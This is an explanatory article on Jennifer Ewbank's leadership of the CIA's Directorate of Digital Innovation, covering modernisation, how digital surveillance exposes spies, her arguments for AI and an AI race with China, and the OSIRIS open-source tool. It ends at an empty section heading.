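# Jennifer Ewbank at the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and her statements on AI

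## The directorate Ewbank took over in 2019 and what she set out to change

Jennifer Ewbank is a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who ran the agency's Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI) from October 2019 until January 2024, according to her profile in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The DDI is one of the CIA's five directorates, each led by a deputy director. Under Ewbank, it covered information technology, cybersecurity, spying through computer networks, data, open-source intelligence and artificial intelligence.

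AI is the main reason people outside the intelligence world might read her speeches. AI chatbots became a mass-market product during her four years in the post. Her directorate housed the CIA's work on AI, and she talked about that work at conferences and on podcasts while she still held the job. Her own words also make up most of the public record of her tenure, and they call for some caution because a serving official has secrets to keep and an institution to promote. Event organisers' biographies, which credit her with transforming the agency's technology, are reliable on which posts she held but offer little evidence of what she achieved in them.

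Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is information that comes from people, including foreigners who secretly work for the CIA. An operations officer, or case officer, recruits and manages those sources. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, comes from publicly available material such as newspapers, broadcasts and social media. A large language model is an AI system, trained on a large amount of text, that can summarise, translate and answer questions.

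### Why the CIA wanted a digital directorate

In September 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, asked a group of officers to review the agency's organisation. In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, Brennan (2015) wrote that the agency was changing because policymakers faced a wider and faster-moving range of problems and technology was advancing at an unprecedented pace. He added that digital technology could improve operations but also threatened their security. His plan included a directorate that would spread digital and cyber skills throughout the agency, look after the careers of its digital specialists and oversee the standards of their tradecraft, meaning the methods officers use to work without detection.

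The DDI opened on 1 October 2015 as the first new directorate since 1963, joining the directorates of Operations, Analysis, Support, and Science and Technology. The CIA opened ten "mission centers" the same day (CIA, 2015). Each center deals with a region or a problem, such as counterterrorism, and draws officers from all the directorates. Brennan therefore meant the DDI's specialists to work inside other people's operations from the beginning.

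The directorate started from a low base. In FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015), Stephen Slick, a former CIA official, said the agency had never been "at or even near the cutting edge" of information technology, for reasons of security, culture and occasionally money. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, recalled that outside executives had once reviewed its systems for him and found them pretty good, but at about double the price they should have been. Sean Roche, the new directorate's second-in-command, wanted to retire old systems aggressively and said doing it gradually would not work.

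Andrew Hallman, the first head of the DDI, had also complained that security rules separated the agency's data collections. In Nextgov's *CIA official looks to free 'captive' data* (2015), he described a "balkanized" system in which it was hard to look across the agency and see everything it held. Ewbank took up this existing programme when she arrived four years later wanting simpler systems and fewer silos. The work was still unfinished, which suggests it was difficult.

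At its launch the directorate had three main parts: an open-source centre, a centre for cyber threats and operations, and the agency's IT department. CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) traces the open-source branch to a much older office, which began monitoring foreign radio, including Nazi Germany's, in February 1941. The same account also describes a "Digital C-Suite" of three senior officials. The chief information officer is responsible for the agency's IT, the chief information security officer for defending it, and the chief data officer for how the agency manages its data. Ewbank oversaw all three, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Jennifer Ewbank*, a biography from her time in office. In *Digital Innovation and the Next Frontier of Intelligence* (2024), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, she said these officials had authority over the whole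 agency, which gave her a reach well beyond her own staff.

She said this staff numbered thousands of people around the world. There is one rough public figure for the budget. *Sean Roche*, The Cipher Brief's biography of the former deputy, says he built it to more than $3 billion a year. A man's own biography is a weak source for his achievements, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.

Some of the CIA's technology lay outside her control. The Directorate of Science and Technology makes physical devices. On Tech Transforms' *Unparalleled Innovation with Jennifer Ewbank* (2022), she compared it to Q in the Bond films and described the DDI as its counterpart for "the ones and zeros". During her tenure the agency appointed its first chief technology officer and set up a Transnational and Technology Mission Center. CIA's *Technology at the Agency* describes the officer and the center as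 partners of the two directorates, so an advance in CIA technology between 2019 and 2024 could have come from any of them.

### Ewbank's route to the job

Ewbank began her career as a diplomat. She told The Entropy Podcast in 2025 that she had joined the State Department to do her part against communism, and that once the Cold War was over she planned to go home to the San Francisco Bay Area and start again. Without telling her, her sister gave Ewbank's résumé to a friend, a former senior CIA officer. When a recruiter called, Ewbank did not believe him, but a few weeks later she went to a hotel room in San Francisco to meet him.

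She spent most of the next three decades in the Directorate of Operations, largely abroad. She served four tours as chief of station, the CIA's senior officer in a country or, in one case, a region. She also ran the agency's dealings inside the United States with companies, universities and other parts of government, a job she has called a favourite.

Ewbank was not a technologist. She said on SpyCast that her last programming class was in Fortran, a language from the 1950s. She wrote her programs on punch cards, handed them in at a computer centre and got a printout the next day. When Gina Haspel, then the CIA's director, asked her to lead the DDI, she accepted and then wondered whether she had a "digital deficit" for the job. Within a week or so of arriving, she had to speak at the directorate's annual event and told the audience they were probably wondering why she was there.

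Ewbank has since said that the DDI had excellent engineers and needed somebody who knew what their work was for. As a chief of station, she had led DDI teams in several places without telling them how to build a network or run a cyber operation. Her self-assessment is flattering, but it fits Brennan's plan, since he created the directorate to serve the rest of the agency.

### Purpose, simplicity and integration

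By her account, Ewbank first changed how her staff briefed her. They would arrive with 59 slides and ask for two hours to go through a programme in depth. She sometimes accepted that, but mostly she wanted them to start with what she called the big why, which meant what adversaries were doing and what colleagues in the field needed right now. Then they could explain where the programme was heading and how it would get there. She thought a team deep in the details of an important project could lose its connection to the problem it was meant to solve.

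Ewbank left the design of the systems to her engineers but required that the CIA's IT become simpler, easier to defend and quicker to change. Those aims support each other, because every extra system needs staff and security patches and gives an intruder one more way in.

Her third theme was integration, and she drew on her own years in the field. For decades, she said, a case officer went out to do the job and occasionally somebody came to "sprinkle technology over the top". By 2024 she considered that unworkable, partly because sensors and data analysis had made it much harder for officers to operate abroad. She wanted data scientists, cyber specialists and open-source researchers to work alongside operations officers and analysts from the start. Stealing a secret is expensive and may endanger the source, so open-source researchers should first establish how much of the information is already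 public, and the case officer can then collect the rest.

The directorate also ran a DDI University to raise digital skills across the CIA's workforce, so that the rest of the agency could use what the DDI built. It worked with companies in "innovation hubs", often unclassified, where small teams could test an idea and drop it quickly if it failed.

It is hard to tell from outside how far any of this changed officers' daily work. Ewbank said on SpyCast that the DDI was at the table for every major issue, from Ukraine to the Taiwan Strait. That is some evidence of the directorate's standing, but being included in discussions is much less than the side-by-side work she described.

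### The risk of doing nothing

Ewbank said that in operations a person's life was sometimes at risk, and that officers did everything they could to reduce that risk. After she moved to technology, she came to argue that "the risk of inaction" was among the CIA's biggest risks.

She explained this by supposing that the directorate spends $100 million a year on a system that did something useful in 1995. Renewing it keeps that money and the people working on it from going into a replacement, while China, which she called the most capable digital adversary, keeps building. Renewal was therefore "an active decision to not build the thing you need for the future". It seems cautious because nothing breaks and nobody has to defend a new idea, but anyone who wanted to keep the old system needed a better reason than momentum.

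Economists would call this opportunity cost. A $100 million system takes a little over 3 percent of a $3 billion budget, and ten such systems would take a third of the directorate's budget. The argument works well against inertia, because defenders of an old system must justify it each year, as backers of a new one must, but it is much less help in deciding which systems to close.

A system from 1995 that still gets $100 million a year probably does something that somebody relies on, so the agency has to keep it running, and pay for both systems, until the new one works. Ewbank's example doesn't include the cost of a replacement that fails. If a new system cost $300 million over three years and never worked, the agency would have spent $600 million, including upkeep of the old system, and would still have only the old system.

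Old software can be easier to break into, which supports her case, but new software has flaws that nobody has found yet, and a breach in the wrong CIA system could expose the sources whose lives she spoke of protecting. She agreed that secure delivery was very important and said the directorate had to be both secure and fast. She did not say which should take priority when the two conflicted.

Ewbank wanted people to experiment with open-source material, which carries less risk than secret material. She described the open-source branch as the place where the DDI could try things, fail occasionally and move quickly. OSIRIS, the agency's language-model tool, came out of that branch. Lessons learned there could then be applied to more secure systems. This seems a sensible way to develop new tools, but it is less useful for something like a worldwide secure communications network, where there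 are few places to fail without serious consequences.

### Three priorities and five values

Ewbank set out her priorities in an interview at Tech Forecast, an event that GovExec (2022) held on 13 September 2022. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that she put the sophistication and scale of the cyber threat from China first and AI second. She wanted the CIA to be the first to build "seamless" AI capabilities and said it would have to work "smarter, harder, and faster" to win the race.

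Her third concern was capacity. The directorate could not meet the high demand for digital help, and choosing what to put first was often difficult. Of the three concerns, this one probably shaped her working week the most. It also shows why the $100 million example matters, since old systems tie up the same people and money that everyone else is asking for. In 2025 she said more bluntly that the answer to a technical requirement could not always be another hundred people and another hundred million dollars.

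She also named five values that the DDI was trying to practise, and said that government does not traditionally emphasise them:

- break barriers, by which she meant thinking in new ways and challenging assumptions
- take risks
- embrace failure, because people do not learn without it
- adopt a culture of innovation
- integrate across silos

The middle three nearly amount to a single instruction to try things and accept that some will not work. An organisation short of capacity also needs to know when to stop trying, but no value on the list covers that. Her speeches that year also favoured trying new things. Trajectory Magazine's *CIA Deputy Director for Digital Innovation* (2022) reported that in a keynote that April she used the video-rental chain Blockbuster as an example of what happens to organisations that fail to innovate. Her example leaves out companies that go under because they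 bet on the wrong new thing.

### Outside evidence of modernisation

The CIA keeps most details of its systems secret, so outsiders cannot count how many old ones Ewbank shut down, but some large purchases are public. In November 2020 the agency chose Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for its Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract, which lets the CIA and the 16 other intelligence agencies rent computing power and software from commercial providers. The contract could be worth "tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years, according to CIA procurement documents cited in Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020). The CIA and all five companies confirmed the award in Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020).

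The earlier contract, from 2013, had gone to Amazon alone. Under C2E, five companies compete for each piece of work, at classification levels up to top secret, which should make it harder for one supplier to lock the agencies in. In 2020 that competition was still partly theoretical because only Amazon had clearance to host data at every level. Microsoft was the closest to joining it.

In 2022 Ewbank called cloud computing the foundation for everything else the DDI was building, and the chief information officer worked under her. But neither report mentions her, and the CIA had issued procurement documents in 2019, when she took over only in October. The contract is good evidence that the CIA modernised during her tenure, but not that she was the cause. It also only allowed the agencies to buy cloud services, and it does not show which old systems they gave up.

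Other changes may also have begun before Ewbank took over. The CIA dates a re-engineering of how it manages intelligence data to 2019, but Hallman was still in charge that June, when the CIA (2019) reported on a public talk he gave. Ewbank has said that the open-source branch coped with the pandemic because it had already moved largely to automated methods. Much of that move must have happened before she arrived, because she had been in the job for only about five months when the pandemic reached the United States.

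The CIA's AI office opened in January 2021. Its head, Lakshmi Raman, said on the agency's podcast, *The Langley Files*, that Ewbank had selected her to be director of AI. The host of *The Entropy Podcast* introduced Ewbank as the office's founder, but Raman's remark supports only the narrower claim that Ewbank chose the person who ran it.

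## How digital surveillance exposes spies, and what Ewbank said about it

Ewbank told SpyCast that sensors and data analysis were working against case officers every day. Other American officials call this problem ubiquitous technical surveillance, which the FBI defines as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The Justice Department's inspector general quoted that definition in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) and wrote that some people at the FBI and the CIA had called the threat "existential".

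Most of the danger to spies comes from combining the records of cameras, phones and bank cards. These technologies have been around for decades, and a spy could often manage the risk from any one of them.

### How separate records expose a person

The FBI sorts the data into five kinds: images and physical observation, electronic signals, payments, travel and online activity. A case officer might fly into a foreign capital posing as a businessman. Border guards scan his face and fingerprints. His phone connects to a series of masts as he crosses the city, and street cameras with facial recognition can identify him. His bank has a record of the restaurants where he paid, his hotel has his passport number, and advertising companies have his browsing history.

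A spy's cover can fail if two digital records about him disagree. If he visited the country six years ago under another name, his fingerprints will match a record with a different name from the one on his passport. If his online history begins a month before the trip, his claim to twenty years in the shipping business looks doubtful. Records that agree can also reveal a meeting, for example by placing his phone and a defence official's phone in the same park for the same hour.

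A security service can discover a spy's activity long after it happens. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA station chief, described the old rule to the columnist David Ignatius: "If you didn't get caught red-handed, you didn't get caught." In *A band of innovators reimagines the spy game for a world with no cover* (*The Washington Post*), Ignatius (2025) explained that stored data has ended that rule. Investigators who start to suspect an officer in June can go back and see who was near him in January.

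Phone records alone have been enough to expose spies. In 2011 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah caught a group of CIA informants in Beirut after getting access to phone company records, according to Susan Landau (2025), in *The FBI's Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age*. It looked for small sets of people who communicated only with one another. Landau, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, pointed out that the United States had used similar methods in Iraq and Afghanistan and should have expected its opponents to copy them.

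A case from Mexico City in 2018 shows how phone records and camera footage can together expose an official's contacts. A hacker hired by the drug cartel of "El Chapo" watched people going in and out of the American embassy and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain his call records and location, then followed him through the city's cameras and identified the people he met. An FBI agent told the inspector general's staff that the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources or cooperating witnesses. Part of this account comes from a person with ties to the cartel, but the FBI supplied the detail about the cameras.

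Some of this data is for sale. In 2016 Mike Yeagley, a data scientist, bought location data that phone apps had collected in Syria. He looked for phones that had spent time near Fort Bragg, the home of America's most secret special operations forces, and had later turned up in Syria. According to Ignatius, he found a cluster around a disused cement plant, the secret headquarters of the American task force fighting the Islamic State. Commanders assumed he had hacked the data, and he had to tell them he had bought it. More recently, a Belgian journalist got two weeks of phone locations from 2025 free from an American data broker and could still identify people, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

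Recognition software is harder to judge. In 2018 Aaron Brown, then a CIA case officer, warned on an internal blog that computers would soon recognise people by the way they walk, and a colleague dismissed this as "threat porn". In May 2025 researchers reported that FarSight, a model that combines gait, body shape and face, was 83 percent accurate at verifying people up to 1,000 metres away, and 65 percent accurate when the face was obscured. Brown called that powerful, but verifying means checking whether somebody is a particular person, which is much easier than finding that person in a crowd. In a city of 2 million, a system with a hypothetical 1 percent rate of false matches would wrongly flag 20,000 people. It would be more useful for tracking somebody already under suspicion.

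### Why missing data can also draw attention

Trying to leave less data behind can also expose a spy. An intelligence source told Ignatius that the CIA once gave a network of spies in a Middle Eastern country cheap "burner" phones and told them to switch the phones on only to send operational messages. The local security service wrote an algorithm to find rarely used phones, and it exposed the network. The story comes from one anonymous source, and Brown wouldn't discuss it. The method makes sense, though, because most people leave their phones on and carry them everywhere. A phone that goes offline whenever its owner goes out for the evening can look odd for the same reason.

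A missing online history can also raise suspicion. Someone who claims to be a 45-year-old banker but has no professional profile, old photographs or former colleagues online may seem to be hiding something. The CIA has long used officers under "nonofficial cover", who pose as private citizens instead of embassy staff. These officers now need a consistent digital past that goes back years, which the agency can't create in the week before a posting.

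Many innocent people dislike social media or switch their phones off, so a gap in someone's digital record gives a security service a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the person is a spy. The gap matters most when the person already has access to secrets or has met a foreign diplomat.

Digital surveillance can put sources at risk even after they stop spying. Ewbank said on SpyCast that case officers wonder about their old sources for the rest of their lives but can never look them up on Google, because even a search might compromise the sources.

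### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up figures shows why a few meetings can be enough. Suppose a security service has identified a CIA officer in a city of 2 million people and can tell from phone data who was near her each time she went out. Suppose also that an ordinary resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being near her on any one outing.

On one outing, about 2,000 residents will be near her by chance (2,000,000 ÷ 1,000), and her source is hidden among them. Only 1 in 1,000 of those will also be near her on a second outing, which leaves 2. After a third, the expected number is 0.002, so anyone near her all three times is very unlikely to be a random passer-by.

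In practice, this can also be done with very little data. The inspector general cited 2015 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90 percent of the time, even though the data contained no names.

The sum assumes that people move independently of the officer and of their own past habits, but neighbours and colleagues don't. If 500 people live or work close to her and each has a 1 in 2 chance of being nearby on any outing, about 62 will be there all three times. The service would have to rule those people out, which it can often do by checking addresses and employers. A source who works in the next building would be harder to find than the sum suggests.

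It also assumes the service knows which three outings to compare. If the officer went out 50 times and met her source on three of them, the service would have to look for anybody who was near her at least three times. With the same invented odds, about 38 ordinary residents would match by chance. If she met the source five times and the service looked for people near her at least five times, the expected number would fall to about 0.004. So a long relationship, which often makes a source valuable, also gives the service more data to work with.

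### The CIA's worries before Ewbank and her "ubiquitous sensing"

CIA leaders saw the problem well before Ewbank took over the DDI. David Petraeus, then the director, said in a 2012 speech that the agency had to rethink its ideas of identity and secrecy. The agency set up a CCTV Working Group and later replaced it with a Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance Working Group. Chafetz recalled that the change came because people realised that payment systems, mobile apps and Wi-Fi hubs mattered as well as cameras. In 2018 Chafetz became the first "Chief of Tradecraft" in the Directorate of Operations, a post that took over from the second group.

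He retired in 2019, and so did Duyane Norman, who had tried to build a "station of the future" to test digital tools overseas. Norman says he told Haspel as he was leaving that she was "the CEO of Kodak", the film company that missed the change to digital photography. Haspel put Ewbank in charge of the DDI that year.

Ewbank described the problem publicly in September 2023, in ExecutiveGov's *Video Interview* (2023). She called it "ubiquitous sensing" and said that "something is always recording what we do, where we go". She said technologies such as commercial satellites, facial recognition cameras and the phone in everyone's pocket made it hard to stay undetected on a dangerous mission. She added that the CIA had to adopt such technologies for its own work and protect itself from adversaries who used them. She also made a political argument linking AI to the power of authoritarian states,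 which is part of her wider case for AI.

A year later on SpyCast, she added "big data analytics" to the list. This is closer to the real difficulty, because the sensors are much less dangerous if nobody can search what they collect. She said officers needed "every possible advantage", which was one of her reasons for wanting the DDI's specialists beside them. She gave no example of an operation those specialists had saved, and she probably couldn't have given one.

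The CIA gave much the same account after she left. In a 2024 article, *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*, which quotes her successor, Juliane Gallina, the agency asked readers to imagine being an officer in an authoritarian country where hundreds of devices track their location and cameras on every corner feed the government's facial recognition software. The similarity suggests that Ewbank was explaining the agency's shared view rather than a theory of her own.

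No source shows Ewbank using the phrase "ubiquitous technical surveillance", although the CIA had a working group of that name before she took over the DDI. She said "ubiquitous sensing" in 2023 and 2024, and wrote it in a 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but the FBI's definition of ubiquitous technical surveillance includes analysing data, while "sensing" on its own describes only collecting it.

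### What the 2025 audit confirmed

The inspector general's audit is the best independent evidence that the problem was as serious as Ewbank said. It covered roughly 2018 to January 2024, which includes her whole time at the DDI. The auditors interviewed about 80 FBI officials, as well as people at the CIA.

The inspector general was not impressed by the FBI's response. In December 2022 he had already told the bureau that its efforts were "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI then made the threat a top-level risk and formed a team of senior officials to find its weak points. A year later the team's written analysis was a single page of general remarks. It left out most of the weaknesses identified in a far more detailed study by the FBI's own counterintelligence division. The FBI replied that the page was only an outline and that it would document how it had dealt with each weakness.

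Training was also limited. All employees had to take a 45-minute course every two years, but the advanced courses were optional and had few places. Landau called this "woefully inadequate" and said that learning to use security tools properly takes hours or days. MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025) has since warned state and local bodies, including police, about risks from police radios, Bluetooth devices and social media.

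None of this shows how well the CIA was doing. The audit has an appendix on lessons from the CIA, but its contents are redacted in the public version. In his 2022 memo, the inspector general mentioned a partner agency, unnamed in the public text, whose officials credited their progress to agency-wide coordination and direction from the top. Even if it was the CIA, the credit might not belong to Ewbank, since Chafetz's tradecraft post was in the Directorate of Operations, not hers.

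### Whether human spying can adapt

Ewbank's answer was that the CIA can use the same kind of data. In her Aspen paper, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, she wrote that AI could help identify potential sources and learn about their daily lives before an officer approaches them. AI could also help the agency assess the digital surveillance its officers would face.

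This is a reasonable answer, but the local security service has an advantage over the CIA. It can order the phone company to hand over its records, and it runs the cameras and the border, while the CIA has to buy or steal what it can. Misjudging the surveillance around a meeting is also more serious than picking the wrong person to recruit, because the CIA's source may die, whereas a bad choice of recruit may only waste some months.

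She also argued that some secrets will only ever exist "in the minds of dictators, despots, and terrorists". Brown, who left the CIA in 2021 and founded the AI company Lumbra, at least partly disagrees. He told Ignatius that when a leader makes a decision, someone has to take a step that shows up in data. Both can be right at different times, since an order to move troops leaves traces, but a president still deciding whether to invade may have told two people and written nothing down. Ewbank's argument is strongest for intentions like these. It explains why the CIA would still want human sources, but it doesn't show that the CIA can meet them safely.

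Ignatius doubts that it can without big changes. He wrote that modern technology had "shattered" cover and tradecraft, and that face-to-face spying would become the exception. His interviewees were harsher. Norman said the CIA had been trying to build "faster horses", and Edward Bogan, another former officer, said its technology could feel like a "sarcophagus" compared with what was happening outside. Chafetz remembered an instructor who insisted that new officers still had to learn the basics, which Chafetz thought could now give an operation away.

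Their experience matters, but many of the people Ignatius interviewed now work for companies that sell new intelligence technology, so they benefit if readers think the old methods are obsolete. Norman and Chafetz also left the CIA in 2019 and Brown in 2021, so their first-hand knowledge is better for the period when Ewbank arrived at headquarters than for 2024, when she left.

A CIA spokesperson told Ignatius that the digital environment offered as many opportunities as challenges and that the agency was using "many of the same technologies to recruit spies and steal information". The spokesperson's position is very close to Ewbank's, but the spokesperson gave no examples. Brown was kinder than the other critics about the people still at the agency, saying that some of its smartest officers were working on the problem all day and finding unique solutions.

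Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, replied to Ignatius in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), speaking for himself and not the agency. He thinks Ignatius puts too much weight on how long data lasts, and that the bigger change is AI's ability to search it automatically. Security services once had far more material than their staff could read. Even so, he argues, no service can investigate all the innocent behaviour in a city that looks just like spying. But a service can investigate everything odd that a known CIA officer does, so he expects cover to matter more than before.

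Mulligan goes further than Ewbank and argues that intelligence from human sources will become more important. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted calls cheaper to collect and analyse, more countries will have them, and the United States will have less of an advantage. AI will also produce convincing fakes. If a government hid its real phone calls among ten times as many fake ones, a human source might be the only way to tell which were real.

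That argument is about how much a good source would be worth. It doesn't show how many the CIA could recruit and keep alive, and Mulligan says his article makes few claims about current operations. A source can become more valuable partly because sources have become harder to run. Ignatius expects the CIA to keep risking lives for an occasional, very valuable piece of information. He and Ewbank may therefore disagree less about whether human spying will survive than about how often it will be worth the danger, though she has not said how often she thinks it will be.

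## Her case for AI in office and the OSIRIS tool, 2022 to January 2024

The sensors that endanger case officers also give the CIA far more material than its staff can read. Ewbank called this growth in data both a challenge for secret work and a "powerful potential capability" in ExecutiveBiz's *CIA's Jennifer Ewbank Talks AI Risks & Opportunities* in September 2023. While in office, she argued mainly that the CIA could keep up with the data only by working with machines, and that the United States was in a technology race with China and had to win it. OSIRIS, the language-model tool her directorate built, is the best public test of her argument about data.

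### "Innovate or perish"

On 24 April 2022 Ewbank gave the opening keynote at GEOINT Foreword, a science and technology day held before a large conference on intelligence from maps and satellite images. According to Trajectory Magazine, she described a "digital and cyber arms race" and ended with "Innovate or perish". Much of the speech covered her usual themes of integration and partnership. She praised the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden for combining human sources, intercepted signals and satellite images. She also pointed to Ukraine, where companies and news organisations were using commercial satellite images to expose false claims about the war.

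Ewbank distinguished data from information and information from insight, and said the CIA would need automation and AI to get from one to the next quickly enough.

To take an invented example, suppose the CIA collects 50,000 social media posts from one country in a day. The posts are data. Software translates and sorts them and finds that 400 people in the same border province are complaining about a diesel shortage, which is information. An analyst gains an insight by remembering that the country's army bought up civilian diesel before its last invasion. Software can sort the posts far faster than people can, but a person has to know that the shortage is worth comparing with the last invasion.

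In the same speech she called open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort", meaning that officers should look there before they try to steal anything. In 2024 she told SpyCast that the agency used to say this without doing it, because for decades people had given secret reports more weight. She thought the CIA was finally doing it, but the phrase was probably still partly an aspiration in 2022.

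### How fast the data grows

Ewbank quantified the problem in a LinkedIn post that summer, writing that about 90 percent of the world's data had been created in the previous two years and that people were adding 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CIA's Jennifer Ewbank*. IBM had been using both figures to promote its data products since about 2012, and they can't have been right both then and when Ewbank posted. If 90 percent of all data is less than two years old, the total grows tenfold every two years, so the daily flow would have grown about 100,000-fold in a decade.

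Her argument holds despite the bad numbers. If the material an office has to translate doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years, and an office with 100 translators would need 3,200. Ewbank made the same point on SpyCast, saying the agency could never hire people along an exponential curve.

But the world's total output of data is a poor guide to the CIA's workload, because much of it is duplicates, machine logs and private video that no analyst would want to see. A better measure would be how much useful foreign material goes unread, and she never gave a figure for that.

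### The "digital Sputnik moment"

Ewbank made her fullest political argument at The Cipher Brief's Threat Conference, apparently in the autumn of 2022, because she said six and a half decades had passed since Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, which shocked the American government and industry into the space race. Ewbank said she had watched adversaries undermine confidence in elections, hold infrastructure to ransom and steal intellectual property, and had asked herself each time whether this was "our digital Sputnik moment". She now thought that moment had come, because China was investing in cyber capabilities, AI and quantum computing and stealing American technology.

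She presented the race as a choice between technology that serves society and technology that controls it. She called states that use digital tools to monitor and control their people "digital autocracies," a phrase she had already used on Tech Transforms that March. She said there that such governments treat their own citizens as "guinea pigs" for tools they can later use against other countries.

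At the conference she also cited Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world. She said freedom had been declining for about 16 years, roughly as long as people had been carrying smart devices. The timing is weak evidence that the devices caused the decline, because those years also included a financial crisis and several wars, and smartphones spread just as widely in countries that stayed democratic.

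The Sputnik comparison is flawed because Sputnik was a single launch that everybody noticed, while China's progress in AI has been gradual and covers many technologies. It is therefore hard to say when a Sputnik moment occurred, or how Americans would know they had caught up.

### Her forecast about doctorates

Ewbank's most specific evidence was a forecast that within three years China would produce nearly twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the United States. She said the ratio would be three to one if international students were left out of the American count.

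She didn't name a source, but her figures match a forecast that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in August 2021. Its researchers expected Chinese universities to award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. The forecast was fairly reliable because they based it on enrolments, and many of the students had already started.

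Later figures suggest that China was on course. Its education ministry counted about 87,000 new doctorates in all subjects in 2023. If four in five were in STEM, roughly the same share as in 2019, about 70,000 were STEM doctorates.

The three-to-one figure is less useful because it makes the American workforce look smaller than it is. It implies that about 14,000 of the 40,000 American doctorates go to international students and leaves them out, though most have historically stayed in the United States to work. The figure does show how much the country relies on foreign talent, including talent from China, so a change in visa rules could affect the workforce sooner than anything American schools do. Ewbank spent part of the speech on a Washington robotics club for children aged five to 15, and even the oldest were about a decade away from a doctorate.

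China also has more than four times as many people, so under the 2021 forecast the United States would still award about twice as many STEM doctorates per person. But total numbers probably matter more for how much research a country can do, so Ewbank had reason to worry.

### Is it a race?

A serious objection to Ewbank's argument is that talking about an AI race can make such a race more dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in 2018 that this language could encourage countries to cut corners on safety and make it harder for them to cooperate. When an American official says there is "no time to lose", Chinese officials have a reason to hurry too, which can then seem to prove her right.

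Countries can also misjudge how far ahead a rival is. In the mid-1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than the United States was. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane helped show that this "bomber gap" didn't exist. In her speech, Ewbank praised the U-2 as a triumph of cooperation between the CIA and the aircraft company Lockheed but didn't mention that part of its history.

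Her defenders could reply that China had decided to compete long before she spoke. Martin and Manson (2023) noted in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. It might not slow down if the United States did. China's progress also does not seem exaggerated, as the bomber gap was. In 2025 Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI director, said that Chinese models "have closed the quality gap", according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025).

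The reply works well for most of what Ewbank wanted in 2022, since training more engineers and using AI to read foreign newspapers are sensible even if nobody is racing. It works less well for the most powerful AI systems, where the harm from a rushed mistake could outweigh the benefit of a lead. Ewbank argued for winning the race to artificial general intelligence only after she left the CIA.

### Law, ethics and the AI office

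By September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Ewbank was more specific about what AI could do. She told ExecutiveBiz that she saw opportunities in translation, summarisation, object detection and intelligence analysis. She also warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

She was much vaguer about limits. She told ExecutiveGov that the agency couldn't "dive headfirst blindly into the future" and that values, policies, law and ethics had to be at the core of its AI work. She had also called for an emphasis on law and ethics in her LinkedIn post. But she didn't say what CIA officers may not do with AI, who decides, or what would make the agency withdraw a tool. Even in her 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, she listed only general aims, such as respecting human rights and avoiding bias.

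Secrecy explains some of this, but other officials described real problems without giving secrets away. John Beieler, the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told the Associated Press that developers could not guarantee that a language model had forgotten one piece of information about a person (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, explained that the agency often keeps data sets apart for legal reasons, which makes it harder to connect AI to all of them (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*).

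The strategy of Raman's AI office had three parts: governance, tracking what adversaries do with AI, and using AI in the CIA's own work. She said on the CIA's podcast in March 2024 that the office had an internal process for governing which tools the agency adopts, though she didn't describe a case. The office later added a fourth part, direct support for missions such as analysis and covert action, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*.

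Ewbank was described on The Entropy Podcast as the office's founder, and she neither confirmed nor corrected this. Raman reported to the head of the DDI, so Ewbank may well have had a large part in creating the office, but the CIA doesn't name a founder in its own accounts.

### How OSIRIS works

The CIA's open-source branch once relied on people around the world to listen to the radio, watch television, read newspapers and translate what seemed important. They sent it to Washington, where it was compiled into something like a daily newsletter for embassies and policymakers. Ewbank said the system worked extremely well but couldn't cope with the amount of material online.

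OSIRIS comes at the end of an automated version of that process. Suppose a provincial radio station interviews a governor. Software finds and copies the broadcast, identifies the language, transcribes the speech and translates it into English. A language model then summarizes the event using the translation and other reports. An analyst can read the summary, look at its sources and ask a chatbot further questions.

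Most of these steps predate the chatbot boom. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Ewbank told Tech Transforms that the agency would have to collect, translate, tag, filter and prioritise open-source material at machine speed. The language model then let analysts use the results without reading every article.

A longer chain of software also creates more chances for error. If language identification, transcription, translation and summary each handled 95 percent of items correctly (an invented rate), and their errors were independent, only about 81 percent of items would get through all four without a mistake (0.95⁴). Several reports on the same event would help to catch errors, but an analyst who doesn't speak the governor's language may check the summary against a bad translation.

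### Who uses it and how good it is

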